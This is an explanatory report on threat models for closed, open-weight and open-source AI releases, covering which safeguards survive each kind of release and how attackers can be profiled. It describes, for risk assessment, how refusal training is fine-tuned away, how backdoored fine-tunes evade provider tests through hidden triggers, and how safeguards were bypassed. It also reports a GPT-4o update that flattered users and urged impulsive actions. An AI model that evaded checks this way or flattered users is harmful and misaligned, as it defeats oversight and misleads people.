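# Threat models for open-weight, open-source and closed AI releases

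## Open-weight, open-source and closed releases, and what a threat model is

A developer releases an AI model by making it available to other people. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and let the public use it through a website or programming interface. Others publish the model as files that anyone can download, run and alter. The choice matters for safety because it determines who can use the model, who can change it, and whether the developer can still intervene if something goes wrong. It matters more as the best downloadable models catch up with the best private ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at less than a year.

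### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations are the model's weights. During training, a program works through an enormous number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how the calculations fit together (the architecture) and some code to run them effectively has the model, and can run, copy and change it.

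Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a university group might fine-tune one on text in a language that the developer neglected. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, noted in its 2024 report on public weights that changing one costs far less, and expected the difference to grow. Much of the worry about public weights is that people who could never have built the model can still alter it.

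A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or detect harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the weights, as when a developer trains a model to decline certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as software that scans requests and answers, staff who look for patterns of abuse, and rules under which the company closes accounts. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the leading closed developers often rely on a complex mix of both. Downloaded weights do not come with the scanning software or the staff.

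### Three kinds of release, and one misused name

In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an interface the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually without the training data or training code. In an open-source release, the developer publishes the weights, code and information about the training data, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the model.

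Companies and journalists routinely call open-weight models "open source". Meta's Llama models are the usual example, though their licence restricts what users may do and Meta supplies code for running the models but not for training them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks downloads of open-weight models, uses that term as the most precise one because it covers any downloadable weights, whatever the licence.

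The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written an equivalent for AI, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. It is based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the Initiative calls "data information".

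People often misstate what that last item involves. The Definition does not oblige a developer to hand over every training document. It asks for enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, and it lists what that includes:

- a complete description of all the training data, unshareable data included, covering where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it;
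- a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it;
- a list of all training data that third parties can supply, for a fee or otherwise.

Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, as explained in its accompanying answers to common questions, developers must also share any data they are legally free to pass on. For private data, such as patient records, they need only provide a detailed description. The Initiative reasons that many laws permit training on data but forbid redistributing it, so a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of medicine and leave it a tiny niche elsewhere. Critics reply that anything short of the full data defeats reproducibility and weakens security. They have a point about safety, because an outsider who wants to know whether a private dataset contained hazardous material must trust the developer's description.

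When volunteers tested models against the Definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Most of the well-known models failed, though the models are now old and the Initiative does not treat these results as certificates.

People use the word "open" both for which components a developer releases and for the licences on them. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the Linux Foundation's scheme, calls the first "completeness" and the second "openness". It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", includes the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code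 for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets and copies of the weights from earlier stages of training. A model with a restrictive licence on its weights doesn't qualify even for Class III, the lowest class. The paper adopts the critics' word "openwashing" for developers who call such a model open anyway.

The two schemes can classify the same release differently. A model with freely licensed weights and good documentation but no training code counts as an "Open Model" for the Linux Foundation but fails the Open Source Initiative's test. A hospital's model with a well-described private dataset could pass the Initiative's test without reaching the Foundation's Class I. When assessing a release, it is therefore more useful to record its components and licence than its label.

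*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measured how far practice falls short by scoring the public documentation of 41 model entries against 24 criteria about pretraining, the long first phase of training. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points and the 14 open-source entries averaged 16.07. Part of that difference arises because the availability of code and data also helped decide which group a model went into. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 stated how much data the developer had used, one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets, and none gave access to training code or enough information to replicate the data. An assessor also cannot rely on the documentation for an earlier version, because scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases in the same family and rose in six.

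Users have also moved away from models with available training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, the first year open-weight models overtook truly open-source ones.

### The range from internal use to full openness

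Three categories are still coarse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and argues that the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer releases. The usual reference for finer categories is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table below uses the later, longer list from Bengio and colleagues and adds a row for gated downloads.

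| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model in the developer's own app or site | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning interface | Train a custom version through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
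| Gated download | Download the weights after the developer approves them | LLaMA 1 (Meta), at first |
| Open download | Download, run and change the weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | All of that, and inspect the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, no use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (AI2) |

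In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) identifies making the weights publicly downloadable as the decisive step between closed and open releases. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, cut off a user or shut the system down.

Gated downloads fall between open and closed releases. The developer chooses who gets a copy of the weights, but has no more control over an approved person's copy than over any other. Meta offered LLaMA 1 to approved researchers in early 2023, and by March the files had leaked online. Restricting access to a hosted model is more reliable because the operator can later revoke access. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns.

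A single scale from closed to open also leaves out some differences between releases. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that access to each asset (weights, data, code) can vary by who may have it, for what purposes, and over time. Solaiman's "gradual or staged access" is an example of variation over time, in which a developer watches for trouble at one level of access before moving to the next.

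### Five properties of public weights

Kapoor and colleagues define open models by the availability of their weights alone and attribute five properties to them. The first is broader access. A developer may limit downloads to adults or researchers, for example, but such limits are hard to enforce. The main remaining barriers are expertise and the cost of computing, which are considerable for the largest models.

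The second is greater customisation. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model, compress it or remove parts of it, and can use the same techniques to train away its refusals. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, and similar problems have occurred there, but the developer decides which methods to allow.

Third, people can adapt and run the model locally, on their own hardware, so that sensitive data never leaves the building.

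The fourth property is that the developer cannot take the model back. Hugging Face can remove a file, which stops casual users, but existing copies keep working and people can share them directly. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close it again.

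Last, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use, especially on private machines. But many people run open-weight models through commercial hosting services, which know what models their customers use and could help the developer with some forms of monitoring.

None of the five depends on training data or training code, so an open-weight release and an open-source release of the same model offer much the same opportunities for misuse. The extra material in the open-source release mostly serves people who want to check the model, but it could also help an attacker in at least one case. If a developer filtered hazardous text out of the training data, it would have to explain the filtering to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which would tell an attacker something about what is missing.

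The benefits of public weights come from the same properties as the risks. A clinic can use a model without sending records to another company. Speakers of smaller languages can adapt a model that wasn't designed for them. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which an interface rarely permits. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire models that published results depend on. Security teams can inspect a model and run it on their own systems. Public weights also let more people decide what a model should and should not do, a power otherwise held by a handful of firms, and make it easier for smaller companies to compete.

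Kapoor and colleagues attach caveats to several of these benefits. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Developers of open models generally don't get the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models. Releasing weights publicly does little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. Bengio and colleagues allow that, for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may still outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

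### The parts of a threat model

Whether a release is dangerous depends on who might misuse it and how. A threat model describes this explicitly. AI researchers adopted the practice from computer security. A threat model has six parts: the actor, their access to the AI model, their resources (skill, money, time, equipment), the steps from obtaining the model to causing harm, the defences along the way, and the harm itself.

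Leaving out parts of a threat model distorts the answer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) stresses that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on dangerous materials, for example, can matter much more than anything the model does. The threat model also needs to state the actor's resources, because a lone hacker and a state-sponsored group will work differently. A web summary of the Kapoor paper, Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, warns against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer; the assessor has to check how good their defences are. It makes sense to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do, only after specifying all this.

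A hypothetical case illustrates the parts of a threat model. Two fraudsters want to send fake notices to the customers of a regional bank, in a language they write badly. They have a laptop, a few hundred dollars and ordinary computer skills. They need to obtain a capable model, have it write the notices, vary the text for thousands of recipients, send the notices and collect the money. The harm is the customers' lost savings.

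If the model is closed, the pair need an account. The model may refuse the request or a filter may flag it, but neither is certain, because a fake bank notice reads much like a real one and users do find ways around closed models' safeguards. Volume is the bigger problem, because thousands of similar notices from one account form a pattern that the company can spot. It can then close the account and tighten its filters for everyone. The fraudsters may open another account, but that takes time and risks exposing them.

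If the developer releases the weights only to approved applicants, two people with no institutional backing probably can't get them unless somebody leaks a copy.

With an open-weight release, the pair download the model and no one reviews what they do with it. The model still has its trained-in refusals, but they may not have to remove these themselves, because they can look for a derivative, a copy that someone else has already altered and published. Their main obstacle is hardware. A laptop can't run the largest models, so they use a smaller one or rent computing power from a company that might notice them. An open-source release leaves them in the same position, because a description of the training data doesn't help them write bank notices.

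However the model is released, the messages still have to get past spam filters, the bank's payment checks and customers' suspicion. If these defences stop nearly all such fraud today, the choice of release changes the outcome less than the missing account checks would suggest, but it could change the outcome a great deal if the defences already have trouble handling the volume.

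## List the controls that survive each kind of release

The two fraudsters faced account checks, filters and company monitoring only while the company ran the model for them. So the first working step in an assessment is to list every control the developer is counting on and ask which of them still work on a copy that somebody else holds. This step is easy to skip because the usual lists of safety measures are written for hosted models. Tse and colleagues revisited an earlier, general framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Its measures for medium-risk models relied on identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. The developer loses all of these controls once the weights are public.

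The table lists the controls a developer could start with for each kind of release. An entry doesn't show that the developer uses the control or that it works. The "gated" column covers models that approved people download. If they instead use a less restricted model that the developer still hosts, the "closed" column applies, with a stricter identity check.

| Control | Closed | Closed, with a fine-tuning interface | Gated download | Open-weight | Open-source |
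|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | At sign-up | At sign-up | Once, before the download | Only if a download site or host adds them | Same as open-weight |
| Input and output filters | Developer runs them | Developer runs them and can screen training data too | Holder can switch them off | Anyone can switch them off | Same as open-weight |
| Usage monitoring | All traffic | All traffic and training jobs | None, unless the holder agrees to report | Indirect signs and public copies only | Same as open-weight |
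| Bans | Developer closes the account | Developer closes the account and its custom models | No more downloads, but the existing copy still works | Licence may forbid some uses | Licence permits every use |
| Patches | Reach everyone at once | Reach everyone, though custom models may need retraining | Holder decides | Each holder decides | Same as open-weight |
| Withdrawal | Works | Works, custom models included | Developer can only ask for deletion | Slows new downloads, recalls nothing | Same, and others may be able to rebuild the model |
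| Refusal training | Stays, though users can try to talk their way round it | Customers can weaken it | Holder can remove it | Anyone can remove it | Same as open-weight |
| Training-data filtering | Stays | Mostly stays; customers can teach some material back | Mostly stays; holder can teach some material back | Mostly stays; anyone can teach some material back | Same, and the filter is on view |

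### What happens to each control

Identity checks have limits even for closed models. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A gated download adds a proper check, but only once and only on the applicant. With public weights, only the site that distributes the model or the company that hosts it can check users' identities.

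A developer can enforce filters only on traffic that passes through its own computers. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. For Claude Fable 5, the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A developer can also publish filters alongside weights, and OpenAI offers two safety models built on its open-weight gpt-oss, but anyone running the weights can leave the filters out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds published filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as a starting point for people building products. An assessor should therefore count them as a control against accidents but not against determined attackers.

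Monitoring lets a developer notice patterns that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate successful bypasses, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Developers can then ban users based on what monitoring finds. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, warns that the company may restrict or block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. A developer of public weights has only indirect signs, such as abuse that other companies see on comparable hosted models, or altered copies posted publicly. It also loses the ability to mark the model's output as AI-generated, because a local user can remove the marking, and this makes incidents harder to trace. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Tse and colleagues note that such terms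 do not reliably survive when people modify a model and upload it again.

A developer can patch a hosted model for every user at once, but a patch to a downloaded model helps only if the people who built on it install it. If many products share a base model, they can all carry the same unfixed flaw.

The last two rows concern safeguards inside the weights. Every copy includes the model's refusal training, but Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models, concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that nobody can rely on this training to last once the weights are out. Filtering the training data works better, because further training cannot simply reactivate knowledge the model never had. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after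 training.

That result isn't conclusive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes data filtering as promising for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and cites a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective. A filtered model can also use hazardous information that a user pastes in or it finds through a search tool. The Institute has rated the whole range of controls for open weights, but it calls the ratings its researchers' best guesses, and the table above deserves no more confidence.

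### What published data and code add

Most entries in the last two columns match because misuse rarely requires more than the weights. Repeating the training also requires the data and code. An attacker who had them could leave out the stage that taught the model to refuse, or reuse the recipe for a different model. They could also use the published account of any data filter to work out what data to put back.

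Estimates of how much full openness helps an attacker are mostly guesswork. Almost no one can afford to retrain a large model, and a person who only wants to remove the refusals can change the weights instead. The filtered material is a more serious concern because filtering is the safeguard that holds up best. But much of that material came from the public web, and somebody who knows the subject could probably find it without the developer's help. Full openness seems likely to help attackers little with frontier models and more with small specialised models, which are cheap to train.

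BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5% of those are fully open-source, and that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. These figures are worrying, but they only count open tools and missing safeguards, so they don't show that anyone gained from having the data and code as well as the weights.

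The case for auditors is easier to make, because they can search the data for hazardous text and check whether the developer filtered it. They can also look for poisoned data, which is text planted to make the model misbehave. Hidden misbehaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a backdoor. Open models are more exposed to backdoors than closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems*, because so many parties modify and redistribute them. An auditor who has only the weights can test how the model behaves, but may never find the trigger. One who also has the data and training code can repeat part of the training without the suspect documents to see whether the behaviour disappears, or replicate a developer's result.

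Training sets run to trillions of words or word fragments, too many for anyone to read through, and researchers cannot yet reliably tell which training text produces which ability. This hampers both attackers and auditors. Even if the original dataset is clean, a later party may have added harmful material.

Auditors rarely get the training data. When Thinking Machines released its Inkling model in July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote that its training-data documentation had "almost nothing of interest in it".

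### Fine-tuning interfaces

A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its models gives up part of its advantage. Stanford HAI (2024) described an experiment in which researchers spent 20 cents on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken a model's guardrails. Afterwards the model was more willing to answer many kinds of harmful request, including kinds the researchers had never trained it on. They concluded that the tuning had removed a general restraint rather than taught the model new bad behaviour. Training examples that moderation tools did not flag also worked.

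That was an early model, and providers now run several checks. Microsoft screens the customer's training data, stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harm, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. No category is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, so a general category for advice on illegal acts presumably has to cover both. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) explains how an attacker might get past such checks. The training data can look harmless, and the tuned model can behave well in every test until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows.

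*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that a provider can detect and revoke this sort of misuse, whereas nobody can do either with public weights. The paper is right about revoking, but detection is less certain if hidden triggers work as described. Still, the tuned model never leaves the provider's computers, so filters and monitoring continue to apply when the attacker tries to use it. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service that lets customers bring their own data and training methods. The company places Tinker's risk above that of ordinary hosted access and below that of published weights. It has a commercial interest in that ranking, but the ordering seems right.

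This column of the table can change quickly. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. An assessor therefore has to ask about existing custom models as well as whether the service still accepts new jobs.

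### Stolen weights and imitation

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the stolen copy keeps only the controls that would survive an open-weight release. It loses everything the developer ran around the model, and the developer may not know about the theft. In some ways this is worse than a planned open release, because a developer who expected to keep the model private may never have filtered the training data or tested the model without its outer safeguards. Fable 5, for example, shares its underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The two products differ largely in their safeguards, and a stolen copy would run without the classifiers.

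Stolen model weights initially reach only one group, unlike published weights, which are available to everyone at once. That group is likely to be well-resourced and to have reasons for keeping the weights to itself. There is little public evidence of how often such thefts happen. The best-known leak, of LLaMA 1, is better evidence about gated downloads than about break-ins. Anyone assessing a closed release should evaluate the developer's security separately, and should not take a lack of reported thefts as proof that the security is good.

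A developer can imitate a model without breaking in, by collecting its answers and using them to train another model. OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning recommends this technique, called distillation, to customers as a way to make a small, cheap model perform like a large one on a specific task. A rival or an attacker can do the same with a closed model and then publish the weights of the copy. The original developer's filters, monitoring and bans do not apply to that copy.

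The copy's abilities depend on which answers the imitator collected. If the original's filters blocked hazardous answers, those answers aren't in the training set, but general skill at coding or reasoning may still carry over and be useful for harm. How much dangerous ability spreads this way is hard to say. The controls that matter are per-account rate limits and monitoring for bulk collection, and both have to work before the imitator gets the answers.

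AI companies disagree about whether distillation is a problem. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed a letter, organised by Microsoft in July 2026, defending it as a widely used and legitimate technique. Anthropic did not sign, and in its own statement called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the signatories include NVIDIA, which sells chips to people who run open ones.

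### Withdrawal, and who notices the need for it

The same letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of the weights they publish. But it argues that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe either, because outsiders may be unable to detect their failures and a few companies become single points of failure. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 supports both parts of that argument.

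OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates.

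It also describes how OpenAI came to release the update. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. OpenAI credits its monitoring and user feedback for the discovery, while *Open Technical Problems* credits external evaluation. Ordinary users could see this fault within days. A bypass known only to a few attackers might go unnoticed for much longer, and outsiders looking for it would have access only to the interface.

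If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have restored the old version for everyone. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company can neither add protections against a determined attacker nor revoke access. When *Open Technical Problems* went to press, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. Taking down the official files would still have been worthwhile, since the UK AI Security Institute expects that to slow the spread. A better replacement can also make the faulty model obsolete sooner, although people who want the model for its faults have no reason to switch.

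Access to closed models can end much more abruptly, as Anthropic's customers found in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, it switched both models off for everyone. In *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Bloomberg confirmed with a US official that the order came from the Commerce Department.

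Anthropic disputed the need for this. It argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work, and reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These claims come from a company with a great deal of revenue at stake, though it also responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier interrupts harmless coding requests more often than before. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Fortune).

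The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours and add a safeguard before turning it back on. The same order against an open-weight model might have stopped downloads from American sites, but it would have left every existing copy running. Withdrawal can also be a blunt measure, since security teams and ordinary businesses lost the model for 19 days along with any attackers. The decision rested with one company and one government. Switching the model off did not recall anything users had already obtained, so an imitator could still train on any answers it had collected between June 9 and June 12.

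## Describe the attackers

Whether a control works depends on who is attacking, so interpreting a test result requires knowing what kind of attacker the testers assumed. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people a set of hacking exercises, some with AI help and some without. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports no statistically significant benefit from the AI. RAND then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs commands itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agent solved each exercise in under an hour with little guidance, and that the whole set cost less than $20. Newer models may explain part of the change, but the assumed attacker also changed, from a person who consults an AI model to one who leaves the work to an agent. Anyone relying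 only on the earlier result would have badly underestimated what a novice could do.

Zhang argues that this problem affects AI testing generally. Results depend on the participants' skill, their tools and how long they have, so two companies can appear to have measured the same risk when they have not. The problem is worst for estimates of marginal risk, because comparing two measurements means little if each assumed a different attacker. Companies worry about different attackers, but Zhang argues that a shared standard doesn't require them to agree on which ones matter. They only need to describe attackers in the same terms, so that others can see where they disagree.

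### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's taxonomy covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes attackers by what they can do and leaves out who they are and what they want. It has six attributes and 29 tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: changes the weights | Pioneer: goes beyond what the field thinks possible |
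| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed: none that is relevant | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: does the work and solves problems alone | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, innovates |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one person, or two to four doing everything | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leadership | Specialised: 12–30, defined roles | Structured: 30–100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, formal knowledge management |
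| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted resources, such as a university laboratory | Dedicated: their own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large facilities they can sustain | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000–$50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–$1 million | High: $1–10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
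| Time horizon | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: 1 day–1 week | Deliberate: 1 week–1 month | Sustained: 1–6 months | Enduring: over 6 months |

Some of these attributes are easy to confuse. Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, while domain knowledge means skill in the harmful field. A virologist who has only ever used a chatbot ranks near the top on domain knowledge but at the bottom on technical sophistication. Infrastructure is what attackers already have, and financial capacity is what they could still buy.

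Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the middle tier, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Evidence on the most expensive operations is limited, and Zhang treats the top tier as provisional.

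The time tiers have weaker support. They draw on planning times from 272 cases in an American terrorism database and on how long hackers stay inside a network before anyone notices, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack. AI help may also shorten both. The cut-offs are good enough for describing an attacker, but the difference between a group with $45,000 and one with $55,000 means little.

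A label such as "moderately capable" can hide what matters about an attacker, though choosing one is less work than filling in six attributes. Zhang describes two attackers that label would fit. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate with real expertise, a university laboratory and months to spare, but hardly any money. The other is a criminal group of five with money and some skill with AI, but little knowledge of its targets and only days to work. To represent the graduate, testers would need expert participants and tasks that involve planning. For the criminals, they would test whether the model supplies missing knowledge and speeds up research on targets.

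### What developers' policies leave out

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers, as they stood on April 21, 2026. Magic, an AI start-up, gave one of the most specific descriptions, a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and a $1 million computing budget. Amazon defined a moderately skilled hacker as someone with, for example, an undergraduate-level understanding of the field. Microsoft defined an expert in weapons as someone with a PhD-level education in a related field but did not define its "well-resourced and expert" hacker. Anthropic described several attackers for weapons but none for hacking. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either.

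Several of these policies also promise realistic testing. Meta, for instance, wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang objects that a test can only be realistic if it represents a specific attacker. If a company hasn't defined its attacker, an outsider can't judge whether the model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred.

The descriptions come mostly from developers of closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major Chinese developers of open-weight models, had published little about the attackers they were guarding against, even though they have the least control over their models after release. The survey covered only companies with published policies, though, and others may have done similar work privately. In November 2026, Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, narrowed the gap by writing a framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

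### Two simpler scales

In that framework, Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four types:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They rely on existing software, published jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of refusing) and other ready-made ways round safeguards.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools to fine-tune or edit a model.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a whole model and build agents with it.
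- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

This scale focuses on who can change the model, which is the right emphasis for public weights. But it has no numerical cut-offs. It also leaves out domain knowledge and time, so Zhang's microbiologist and a teenager would both count as ordinary users.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five tiers by their ability to steal a closed model's weights. The table summarises these tiers, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses for the theft of research ideas.

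| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
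| OC4, leading state-sponsored groups | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help |
| OC5, top state priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

Each tier includes the abilities of all those below it. RAND chose a single scale so that companies could match each level of attacker to a level of security, and it acknowledges that this is a simplification. For example, the third tier groups a disgruntled employee who has good access but little money with a gang of ten professional hackers.

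RAND's scale is useful for closed models because the people who would benefit most from a model often can't steal it. In its safety policy, Google DeepMind expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain the most help with weapons, but considers them unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at RAND's third tier. Publishing the weights removes that protection because these actors no longer need to steal them.

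### How skill passes to unskilled users

A closed service can refuse some users, however imperfectly. Public weights are available to all four types of attacker that Tse and colleagues describe, and attackers of different types can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, and then an ordinary user only has to download it.

This already happens on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories (project pages) on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory. The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that build in such a model, recommend one or use one by default, so some users don't need to look for one themselves.

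*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found 11,598 modified models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The two studies searched and counted differently, so their totals don't measure growth. Downloads don't measure harm either, because many people have harmless reasons for wanting a model that never refuses, and one person can download the same file many times.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. Hosting sites could therefore reduce the supply by acting against a small number of accounts, but existing copies would keep circulating. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a community on the 4chan forum that makes fake nude images of real people and shares modified image models and guides to using them. It found that 63% of the models on the community's main archive had disappeared from their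 original site at least once but were still available.

The user of a derivative gets the benefit of a skilled team's work on the weights, but not its laboratory, money or accomplices. The model may supply some domain knowledge, but Zhang cites research that identifies hands-on knowledge, which is hard to write down, as a major constraint on weapons programmes. For an open-weight release, it makes sense to assume that every attacker can get an expert-modified model, and to base the other five attributes on the attacker's own circumstances.

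### The cost of hardware

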